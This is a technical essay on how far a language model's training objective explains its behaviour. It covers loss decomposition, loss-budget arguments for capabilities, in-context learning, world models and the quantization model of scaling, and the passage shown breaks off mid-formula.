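# What training objectives can and cannot explain about AI behaviour: discrete capabilities and graded properties

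## What does it mean to derive a behaviour from a training objective?

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts those numbers step by step to lower some quantity (a loss) or raise it (a reward). That quantity, together with the data or tasks on which developers compute it, is the model's *training objective*. To derive a behaviour from the objective is to argue that the finished model will behave in a certain way, given the objective and some assumption about how well training succeeded.

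People argue from a training objective to a model's abilities all the time, often without noticing. Some say, "It only learned to predict the next word, so it can't really reason." Others say, "It must understand the world, or it couldn't predict text about the world." Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that prominent arguments against humanlike descriptions of AI rely on the simplicity of the objective, and they think those arguments rest on misconceptions about optimisation. The two quoted arguments start from the same objective but reach opposite conclusions, so something besides the objective must be contributing to those conclusions.

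### Next-token prediction and its loss

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns a single task, which is to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of three. The average over the text is the *cross-entropy loss*.

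This average cannot reach zero, because text is not fully predictable. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, set out the usual way to think about the floor. Suppose that at each point in a text there is a true distribution $p$, the frequencies with which human writers would pick each possible next word, and let $q$ be the model's probabilities. Then the expected loss splits in two:

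$$\underbrace{-\sum_w p(w)\log q(w)}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy depends on $p$ alone, so no change to the model can lower it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model, called the *excess loss*, is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a course text, describes it as the average number of extra bits needed to encode the data with a code designed for the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

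Take a toy language in which only three words can follow "The cat slept on the":

| Next word | True frequency $p$ | Model's probability $q$ | Cost in bits under $p$ | Cost in bits under $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
| sofa | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| roof | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

The entropy and the model's loss are both averages of the number of bits for each word, weighted by how often the word really occurs. The entropy is ½×1 + ¼×2 + ¼×2 = 1.5 bits, and the loss is ½×2 + ¼×2 + ¼×1 = 1.75 bits. The difference, a quarter of a bit, is the KL divergence. Better training could remove only this difference, which would leave a loss of 1.5 bits.

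The model with the lowest possible loss is therefore the one that copies the frequencies. If we sample words from it according to its probabilities, "sofa" comes up one time in four, even though "mat" is always the better single guess. This is a small example of deriving a behaviour from a training objective.

In real text, the two parts of the loss are much harder to tell apart. Arora and Goyal borrow a classic sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader has no doubt who "they" are, so the entropy of the answer is zero. If a model splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators, its loss is log 2, or one bit, and all of it is excess. But we need the human's judgment to know that, because the loss on a word doesn't show how much of it is entropy. So, as Arora and Goyal point out, nobody can compute the excess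 from the corpus alone.

Researchers instead fit a curve to the losses of many models and estimate the floor from where the curve levels out. In the formula that Arora and Goyal quote for the Chinchilla family of models, the floor is 1.61 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the excess above it shrinks as parameters and data grow. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.86 nats, of which 1.61 comes from the unpredictability of text and only 0.25 is excess.

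Such floors are uncertain. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, and varies its assumed floor between that value and 0.638, the loss of Kimi-K2-Base, the best reference model in its comparison. If the floor is 0.593, Kimi-K2-Base can still improve by about 0.044 bits per byte, whereas if it is 0.638, the model is already perfect. Presumably nobody believes the model is perfect, but the data do not determine exactly how far it is from the floor within that range.

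The floor also differs between kinds of text. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, treats it as a property of the task. The answer to a sum follows from the question, so its entropy given the question is zero. A request for a story allows many responses, and no model of any size can predict which story the reader had in mind. Real text has some entropy even when the question determines the answer, because people write down wrong sums, and Majumdar notes that even a fully specified program can be written with different variable names and layouts. An ideal predictor still puts nearly all its probability on one answer when the question determines it, and otherwise spreads its probability over the possible answers.

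### Later stages of training

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, and it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, which is called post-training. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses. *Preference tuning*, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts the model towards the answers that people preferred when they compared its outputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on these methods, describes *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* as letting the model attempt tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as whether a maths answer matches the correct one or software passes its tests.

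Supervised fine-tuning shows why the definition of an objective should include the data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which describes how one open model family was developed, explains that this stage applies the same next-token loss as pretraining to prompts and responses. Training on this new data turns a model that continues documents into one that answers prompts.

When a model is rewarded for answers that pass a check, the natural reference point is the maximum reward, which it gets if every answer passes. We can then ask how close training came to that maximum and by what means. The split into entropy and excess does not apply to this kind of reward.

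### Marr's levels of analysis

People reasoned from a known problem to unknown behaviour long before language models existed. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for studying any system that processes information. The *computational* level covers the problem the system solves and its ideal solution, the *algorithmic* level covers the representations and steps that approximate this solution, and the *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry them out. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) introduces the levels with Marr's own example of bird flight. Aerodynamics constrains anything that flies (the computational level), flapping and soaring are different ways of meeting that constraint (the algorithmic level), and muscles, bones and feathers carry out the flapping (the implementation level).

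*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to AI. A psychologist working at the computational level has to guess what problem a mind is solving, but there is less to guess with a language model because its developers wrote the objective down. An analyst can start from the objective, the one thing about the system that people understand well, and reason towards the behaviour, which they understand badly. The paper's main example is work by McCoy and colleagues (2024), who argued from next-token prediction that models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, and found that pattern in letter-counting and cipher tasks.

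Real networks only approximate any ideal solution. Ku and colleagues reply that the ideal is still useful, since each departure from it is something to explain at the algorithmic or implementation level. This seems right, but the choice of ideal matters. Ku and colleagues also compare models with the axioms of probability theory, and describe an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, gave probabilities for logically related events that systematically broke the axioms, much as people's judgements do. Breaking the axioms is a failure in a reasoner, but it may not be one in a predictor of text by people who make the same mistakes. The axioms are a standard chosen by the analyst, so a model can depart from them without departing from the optimum of its training objective.

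A second mistake at this level is to treat one trained model as a theory of the computation. Psycholinguists often use a language model's *surprisal* for each word (the same negative log-probability that the loss averages) to account for how people process sentences. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) objects that a computational-level theory in Marr's sense has to state the goal of a computation, why that goal is appropriate, and the logic of the strategy for reaching it. Choosing one trained model because its surprisal values fit human data selects a particular algorithm without supplying that explanation. Similarly, the fact that one trained network behaves in some way is weak evidence that its objective required that behaviour.

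The computational level may also explain less than we would hope. Keller and Eisenmann observe that we tend to think we know what problem a language model solves because we specify the loss or the reward, yet we cannot predict many of its behaviours from the objective, the data and the architecture. Ku and colleagues acknowledge a view in cognitive science that many aspects of human behaviour have no functional explanation.

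### What a derivation needs

Three things have to be on the table before an argument of this kind can yield a definite conclusion:

- an objective, meaning the formula or scoring rule that training pushes down or up;
- a data distribution, meaning the text or tasks on which developers compute it, and how often each kind occurs;
- an assumption about how close training came to the optimum.

The slogan that language models merely predict the next word specifies only the training objective. It leaves out the data, although the same loss has very different optima on chess records and on love letters. It also leaves out what a network would have to compute to predict either of them well.

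The third item is the easiest to leave unstated. In the toy language, the model gives "mat" a probability of one half if training reaches the optimum exactly, but it never does. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) makes the weaker assumption that the KL divergence per token (the cross-entropy minus the entropy) is at most some small number $\varepsilon$.

How small $\varepsilon$ must be depends on the conclusion one wants. The model in the table is within 0.25 bits of the optimum, yet it gives "roof" the highest probability, so an excess of at most 0.25 bits does not guarantee that a model ranks the most common word, "mat", first. That guarantee holds only below about 0.06 bits, the smallest excess at which another word can match "mat". This excess occurs when a model gives "mat" and "sofa" probabilities of 3/8 each and leaves "roof" at 1/4. Anyone who expects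 "mat" to come first at a larger excess is relying on something other than the loss, perhaps a belief about which errors neural networks tend to make.

### Predicting in advance and explaining afterwards

The same derivation can be far more useful if someone produces it before seeing the behaviour than after. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken claim. One could say that human writing is full of polite agreement, so a good predictor of human writing will agree. If the chatbot had corrected the user instead, one could say that human writing is full of corrections. Both explanations start from the right objective, but their assumptions about the data distribution are chosen afterwards to fit the result. An argument that fits either outcome gives little reason to credit the objective with the one that occurred.

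Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, hold that the mark of a successful explanation is that it lets us predict what would have happened had things been different. They apply this test to explanations of single outputs, but it suits explanations by training objective just as well. Someone who explains a behaviour by the objective should be able to name a change, such as a rarer answer, another corpus or another reward, and say how the behaviour would change with it. McCoy and colleagues meet this test because their argument lets them predict which items will be hard for a model. The models they tested already existed, but that matters little because the prediction follows from the argument without using the test results.

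Explaining a behaviour after it has been observed is useful because many abilities of language models surprised the people who built them, so there was no earlier prediction to check. A good explanation of this kind will usually suggest a new experiment. Until someone runs that experiment, the explanation deserves less confidence than a prediction that has passed a test it could have failed.

### Discrete capabilities and graded properties

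These arguments reach conclusions of two kinds, which seem to have no agreed names. A *discrete capability* is an ability we treat as present or absent, such as adding two numbers or copying a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. A *graded property* is a feature of behaviour that comes in degrees, such as calibration or sycophancy. Calibration is the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives each of many answers an 80 per cent probability, about 80 per cent of them are correct. Sycophancy is the tendency to side with the user regardless of the facts.

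The definition includes the words "one treats as" because whether a model counts as having a capability can depend on how much accuracy one requires. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model that adds 95 per cent of them correctly gets 405 wrong, and one could describe it as either able or unable to add.

According to Harding and Sharadin, having a capability roughly means that a model would reliably succeed if it "tried". To test a model's ability to add, an evaluator first fixes the queries (pairs of numbers), the condition for success (the output is the correct sum), and the background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt and the method for sampling an answer from the model's probabilities. The evaluator then discards the outputs that were not attempts at addition. The model can add if the remaining outputs are reliably correct under at least one set of background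 conditions.

A single success or failure proves little, because a program that prints tokens at random will sometimes print the right sum, and a model that fails on one prompt might succeed on another. The condition about trying excludes coincidences. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding. "Trying" here means only that addition is the best explanation of the output, and implies nothing about a will or an inner life. Harding and Sharadin propose testing this through behaviour. If the model is adding, its output should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. They concede that behaviour alone will not always settle which explanation is best, and that one may have to look inside the network.

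The account does not include a number for "reliably". Harding and Sharadin think the threshold varies with the capability, and that a single situation in which the model produces hate speech may be cause for concern. Even for addition, they say, one needs to know which pairs of numbers the model will be given in use and how much inaccuracy to permit. The model with 405 errors may count as able to add for a pub quiz but not for a bank.

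Other researchers include the cut-off in their definitions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance stays significantly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the model's probability of success. Tasks below one threshold count as statistically impossible, tasks above a higher threshold count as reliably solved, and those in between are uncertain. Arora and Goyal use no cut-off and instead define competence at a skill as a fraction between 0 and 1.

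On any of these accounts, a discrete capability is a graded quantity with a threshold. Whether models cross such thresholds suddenly as they grow is a separate dispute. The term is still useful, partly because people often need to know whether a model has passed the threshold, as the bank does. It also marks a difference in what the objective determines. An ideal predictor of correct sums is right every time, so for addition the objective and clean data together fix an endpoint, and one can ask whether training got near enough to it. Sycophancy has no such natural endpoint. How far an ideal predictor sides with the user depends on how often the people in its data do so and, after preference tuning, on what the raters liked.

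A derivation can show that an objective determines whether a behaviour occurs without showing how much of it occurs. For example, it may establish that a model must lean towards common answers, but not whether the model loses one correct answer in a hundred or one in two as a result. The amount matters even for a yes-or-no conclusion. Someone who derives from an objective that a model "can add" must still give a success rate, on stated sums and under a stated prompt, before anyone can check the claim.

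## Does a low loss guarantee that a model has a given capability?

A low enough loss guarantees that a model has a given capability, provided that the capability matters on enough of the text. A model that lacks the capability has a higher loss on each token that is hard to predict without it. These increases are part of the model's excess loss, which is the loss that better training could remove. A model whose total excess loss is smaller than the sum of these increases must therefore have the capability, at least in part.

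### The loss budget

Let $f$ be the fraction of tokens on which the ability matters, and let $\delta$ be the smallest average excess, in nats, that any predictor without the ability can reach on those tokens. Call the model's average excess $K_{\text{in}}$ on those tokens and $K_{\text{out}}$ on all the others. Its total excess loss is

$$\varepsilon = f\,K_{\text{in}} + (1-f)\,K_{\text{out}}.$$

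Neither average can be negative, so $\varepsilon$ is at least $fK_{\text{in}}$, and $K_{\text{in}}$ is at most $\varepsilon/f$. If $\varepsilon$ is below $f\delta$, then $K_{\text{in}}$ is below $\delta$. By the definition of $\delta$, no predictor without the ability can have a $K_{\text{in}}$ that low.

The argument would fail if a model could do better than perfectly on easy text and so make up for what it loses on sums. In the toy language of the previous section, the model gave "roof" too much probability. It saved one bit whenever "roof" came up and lost one bit whenever "mat" did, but "mat" comes up twice as often. Trades like this always lose on average. For the words that can follow any given context, the inequality $\log x \le x-1$ gives

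$$\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)} \;\le\; \sum_w p(w)\left(\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}-1\right) \;\le\; 0.$$

The left-hand side is the KL divergence with its sign reversed, so the divergence is zero or more in every single context.

If the excess loss is half of $f\delta$, the average excess on the relevant tokens is at most half of $\delta$. A model that adds perfectly on half the sums and not at all on the rest could meet this bound, so the conclusion is weaker than "the model can add".

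$\delta$ is also hard to find, because it can't be higher than the loss of any predictor that lacks the ability. Consider the last digit of the sum of two random two-digit numbers. All ten digits are equally likely, so a predictor that doesn't use the two numbers has a loss of at least log 10, or about 2.30 nats. But the sum is even if both numbers are even or both are odd, and odd otherwise. A predictor that uses only this rule can narrow the answer to five equally likely digits, which reduces its loss to log 5, or about 1.61 nats. Anyone who wants to infer from the loss that a model does more than apply this rule must therefore set $\delta$ no higher than 1.61. There may be better shortcuts that nobody has thought of, and each would lower $\delta$ further.

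### A rare ability costs very little

Suppose an ability matters on one token in a thousand, and lacking it adds 2 nats to the loss on each of those tokens. (If the ideal predictor is certain of the right token, a model with 2 nats of extra loss gives that token a probability of about 14 per cent.) Then $f\delta$ is 0.002 nats per token, and a model is guaranteed to have the ability only if its excess loss is below that.

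For comparison, the Chinchilla formula in the previous section predicts an excess loss of about 0.25 nats for a model with 70 billion parameters, 125 times as much. Such a model could lack this ability, and more than a hundred others like it, and still have the predicted loss. If lacking an ability adds 2 nats on each token where it matters, the ability would have to matter on one token in eight for this excess loss to guarantee it. Some parts of spelling and grammar may matter that often, but adding two-digit numbers surely doesn't.

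More training would not close the gap soon. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) sets out the usual formula, in which the loss is a constant floor plus one term for each resource that shrinks as a power of that resource. If the exponents for parameters and tokens were both 0.3, cutting the excess over that floor from 0.25 to 0.002 nats would take about ten million times as many of each.

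These figures also depend on a floor that nobody can observe. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed data from the original Chinchilla plots and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The formula's published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, but the original team had probably run fewer than 500. For each of four sets of training runs, including this reconstructed data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. Yet at 300 times the largest run, the curves' predictions of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Estimating the floor requires extrapolating even further, because it is the loss a curve predicts at infinite scale.

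To apply the guarantee to our example, we would need to know that the floor is within 0.002 nats of the model's loss. That loss is a little under 2 nats, so we would have to estimate the floor to about one part in a thousand. Nothing in these results suggests that anyone can estimate it that precisely.

The loss floor for the answers to correct sums is known to be zero, so all the loss on them is excess and a researcher can measure $K_{\text{in}}$ directly. But measuring this loss amounts to testing whether the model can add, rather than deriving that ability from the objective.

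The average loss therefore leaves open whether a large model can add. Sometimes the loss can guarantee most of a group of abilities without guaranteeing any particular one. Imagine 500 abilities, each of which matters on its own thousandth of the text and raises the loss there by 2 nats when absent. A model with an excess loss of 0.25 nats can lack at most 125 of them, so it must have at least 375, though perhaps only in part, and the loss does not determine which ones. Explaining why a model has a specific rare ability requires a further assumption, for instance that the ability relies on rules the model also needs for common text.

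### Learning a task from the prompt

The loss-budget argument assumes little about the data. With stronger assumptions, researchers have derived more specific abilities, such as *in-context learning*, in which a language model learns a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) derives this ability from next-token prediction on a particular kind of text.

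In this setting, every training document has a hidden concept that governs what tends to follow what. In short biographies, for example, a nationality tends to follow a name, and an occupation tends to follow the nationality. Formally, each concept is a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each step. A predictor is not given the concept, so it has to infer the concept from a document's earlier words to predict the later ones well.

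The same inference works on a prompt. Suppose the prompt consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". The ideal predictor weights each possible concept by its probability given the prompt:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{concept}}p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt}).$$

As the examples accumulate, the probability concentrates on the concept they share, and the predictor favours "Polish".

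Ordinary documents, however, rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such a jump may be more likely under a wrong concept than under the right one. Suppose each example is four times as likely under the right concept as under a rival, while each jump is up to twice as likely under the rival. Every example then at least doubles the odds on the right concept, and ten examples multiply the odds by more than a thousand. If each jump were five times as likely under the rival, more examples could make the prediction worse. Xie and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the evidence inside each example outweighs the misleading effect of the jumps. They prove that, under this assumption, the predictor's answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit.

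They also assume that the prompt's concept is among those in the training data, and that the model fits the distribution of that data exactly. The conclusion depends mostly on the exact fit, because prompts of this kind are so improbable under the training distribution that a model could fail on all of them with almost no increase in its average loss. By the loss-budget argument, even a very low excess loss therefore doesn't guarantee in-context learning, though an excess of zero does, because it rules out errors on any text that can occur.

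No real network fits its data exactly. Xie and colleagues therefore trained small networks on an artificial corpus of about 10 million tokens, which they generated from five concepts. The networks did learn in context, and their accuracy rose with the number of examples and with the length of each one, as the theory predicts. When the researchers trained a transformer on documents from a single concept, or on random sequences containing every possible transition, in-context learning failed. These two tests give real support to the explanation, because they changed the data and the behaviour changed accordingly. (A *transformer* is the design behind most current language models, in which the network can look back at every earlier token.)

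However, loss did not determine how well the models performed. On one version of the corpus, a recurrent network answered about 96 per cent of prompts correctly, while a transformer with a slightly lower loss answered about 85 per cent correctly.

In-context learning also failed on concepts outside the training data. This limit may be specific to the setting, since the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later work in which transformers matched the Bayesian predictor on classes of functions absent from pretraining. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a Bayesian account for large models in practical use.

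### Keeping track of hidden states

Xie and colleagues derived what an ideal predictor outputs. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues asked what a network has to represent internally to predict well.

One of their examples is a source that repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1, and then a random bit. An observer who starts in the middle of the sequence doesn't know where in the cycle the source is. The observer's *belief state* is the probability of each position, given the tokens so far. Two different belief states can give the same prediction for the next token:

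| Last two tokens | What may come next in the cycle | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | The random bit, for certain | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal chances | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Two pasts can give the same odds for the next token but different odds for the token after it. A predictor that kept only its next-token odds would treat these pasts alike, and would then do worse on the second token. An objective that scores only the next token can therefore require information about a longer future, and an optimal predictor has to distinguish any two pasts that lead to different futures.

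In a recurrent network, the single state passed from token to token must contain that information, because nothing else can carry it to later predictions. A transformer can go back to the earlier tokens instead. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, and offer it as a hypothesis.

They tested it by training small transformers on sources whose hidden states they knew. One source had three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and in theory the points form a fractal. They then examined the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps at each position and each layer adds to. A linear formula that turned those numbers into belief states reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern disappeared, so the formula had not just forced a fractal onto arbitrary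 numbers.

A second source had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's internal representations closely matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next token. No single layer held these distinctions in full, and the researchers could recover them only by combining all the layers.

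The transformer has access to all the earlier tokens, so the information needed to work out the belief state must be available to it in some form. It is surprising that a simple linear formula can extract it, since low loss doesn't require that. Shai and colleagues cite a counterexample, a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the task with 36 belief states perfectly without representing them linearly. The linear form therefore comes from how training finds solutions. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks update belief states by anything like Bayes' rule. Their sources had at most five hidden states and three tokens. In natural language, the belief states would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could hold them only in compressed form.

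### What a competent agent's behaviour reveals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use an agent's success at reaching goals to derive how much information about the environment its behaviour must contain. They define a *world model* as an approximation to the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. In a simplified version, a lever opens a door with some probability that we don't know. Before the next hundred pulls, the agent must commit to one of two goals, either at most $k$ openings or more than $k$. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. By repeating the question with different values of $k$ and noting where the agent's choice switches, we can estimate the probability without pulling the lever ourselves.

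The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities. The agent sees the full state and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. Suppose that for every goal with up to $n$ steps, its chance of success is at least $1-r$ times the best possible chance, where $r$ is its failure rate. Then anyone who can question the agent can estimate each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

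$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-r)}}.$$

If an agent handles goals of 51 steps with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the theorem guarantees an estimate within about 0.11 for the probability of an event that happens half the time. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so a competent agent may still behave as though the event never happens. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned about rare events, much as a low loss doesn't guarantee that a model has rarely needed abilities.

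The result applies only to goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at achieving immediate outcomes even if its behaviour contains no information about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, and lowers the level of generality it requires.

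The theorem assumes that the agent is competent, so deriving its conclusion from a training objective would also require showing that training makes the agent competent. Training usually raises average performance, whereas the theorem requires a minimum level of success on every goal in a set. This difference may matter less in practice than in theory. In an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, yet could still recover the transition probabilities from them with a low average error.

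The proof also shows less than the title can suggest. It shows that an outsider could compute the transition probabilities from the agent's behaviour, but Richens and colleagues are clear that it does not show that the agent uses a model of those probabilities, for example to plan.

### Planets without Newton

A network can predict well without the internal model a physicist would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they will move. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network had learned to organise its data by these quantities.

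They fine-tuned the network on small sets of new tasks whose answers depended only on those quantities, and looked at how it extrapolated. A network that had learned Newton's description should treat two orbits alike when their masses, positions and velocities are similar. This network often did not, and it often treated dissimilar orbits alike as well. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the two masses. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

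The test may be part of the reason for the failure. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, because a heavier planet is pulled proportionally harder but also needs proportionally more force to accelerate. The force on the planet does depend on its mass, but the orbits contained almost no evidence about that mass, and no amount of training on them could have supplied it. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because three of the five formulas left out the distance between the bodies, which can be worked out from the orbits.

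Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict moves usually predicted legal ones, but they did not extrapolate based on the board position. Instead, they tended to group together different positions that had the same legal next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned the networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

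This appears to conflict with the argument that an ideal predictor distinguishes pasts with different futures, but there are at least two ways to reconcile them. First, the networks were not ideal predictors, and a transformer can recompute the position from the list of moves whenever the difference begins to matter. Second, the studies measured different things. Shai and colleagues tested whether the information was present, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network relied on it when learning something new. Pretraining loss doesn't measure performance on new tasks, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on them.

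The conflict with Richens and colleagues is partly about what "world model" means. They use the term for something that predicts the next state, which the orbit network does extremely well. Vafa and colleagues were looking for a particular compact description behind the predictions. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, and either description is enough to predict a planet's next position.

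The amount of context a network receives can influence whether it fits the shape of an orbit or represents the forces behind it. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the earlier failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more related than any other two. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the positions in the training context to make the network more robust to its own errors. A transformer given a long stretch of the orbit as context then fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did. When they restricted the context to the most recent positions, the transformer developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

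A little mechanics shows why the short window helps. For a small time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\mathbf a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. With only two positions to go on, a network can correct that line only by computing something equivalent to the acceleration. With a hundred positions, it can fit a curve and read off the next point. The task is to predict the next position in both cases, and the difference comes from what the network can see.

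### Counting without a counter

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) studies a task for which a low loss does guarantee an ability. Each sequence begins with 1 to 20 object tokens, followed by a marker. The network then has to produce as many response tokens as there were object tokens and stop. Training used next-token prediction and left out four quantities (4, 9, 14 and 17), leaving 16 equally likely ones.

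A network that ignores how many objects have appeared can at best spread its probability evenly over 16 possible lengths. This adds log 16, or 2.77 nats, to its loss per sequence. An average sequence has about 23 tokens to predict, so the excess loss is about 0.12 nats per token, about sixty times the excess loss from lacking the rare ability in the earlier example. Any network with a smaller excess loss must be sensitive to the number of objects. Only a much lower loss would guarantee that it counts exactly, because a network that is perfect except that it cannot tell 19 from 20 has an excess loss of only about 0.004 nats per token.

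The four missing quantities contribute nothing to the training loss, so a network could get them all wrong without increasing it. Yet the networks that Grant and colleagues analysed were more than 99 per cent accurate in tests that included those quantities. Their ability to count to 9 or 17 came from how they generalised, and a low training loss alone could not have guaranteed it.

To find out how the networks counted, the researchers looked for a part of the internal state that behaved like a counter in a computer program. They copied that part from one run into another and checked whether the output changed as it would in the program. For example, if a run that has just counted three objects receives the value from a run that has counted seven, the network should produce seven responses. In recurrent networks, the output usually changed as expected. Recurrent networks with separate tokens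 for objects and responses behaved as if they had a single counter that went up with each object and down with each response.

The counter differed from a variable in a program, though, because copying it failed more often when the numbers were large or the two values were far apart. Grant and colleagues therefore call such variables graded, and note that people show similar effects when they work with numbers. They add that some of the pattern may arise because small numbers were more common in both the training data and the data they used to locate the counter.

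Transformers with one or two layers solved the same task without keeping a running count. At each step they went back over the whole sequence, in effect adding one for every object and subtracting one for every response, and stopped when the total reached zero.

The loss depends only on the probabilities a network outputs, so two networks that give the same probabilities in every context have the same loss, even if they work differently inside. The loss alone can therefore show at most that a network's outputs depend on certain information, such as the number of objects. Locating that information requires a fact about the architecture. For example, a recurrent network can carry the number from the first phase to the second only in its state, so the state must contain it. Even then, the objective does not determine how the state represents the number. An internal value for three that varies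 between 2.8 and 3.2 gives the same answers as one that is always exactly 3, as long as the rest of the network responds to all those values in the same way.

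## Can the objective tell us when a capability will appear?

Developers can often predict a large model's average loss from the losses of smaller models, but they find it much harder to predict the size at which a model will begin to add or translate. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reports that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, follows a regular trend over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale, while performance on some tasks does not improve predictably.

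A model's loss curve can look smooth even if the model gains some abilities suddenly. If a model suddenly acquired the rare ability in the previous section's example, its average loss would fall by only 0.002 nats, too little to notice on an ordinary graph. Whether abilities do arrive suddenly, and whether the objective and the data determine when they arrive, are separate questions.

### How many small steps make a smooth curve

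Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth curve is the sum of many sudden drops. They assume that predicting text depends on separate pieces of knowledge and skill, called *quanta*, each of which a network has either learned or not. A well-trained network first learns the quanta that reduce the loss most. They also assume that how often each quantum helps prediction follows a power law, with a few very common quanta and many rare ones.

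Number the quanta from the most common to the least. The $k$-th one helps on a fraction $p_k$ of samples, where

$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the fractions add up to one. Suppose that learning any quantum lowers the loss from $b$ to $a$ on the samples where it helps. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

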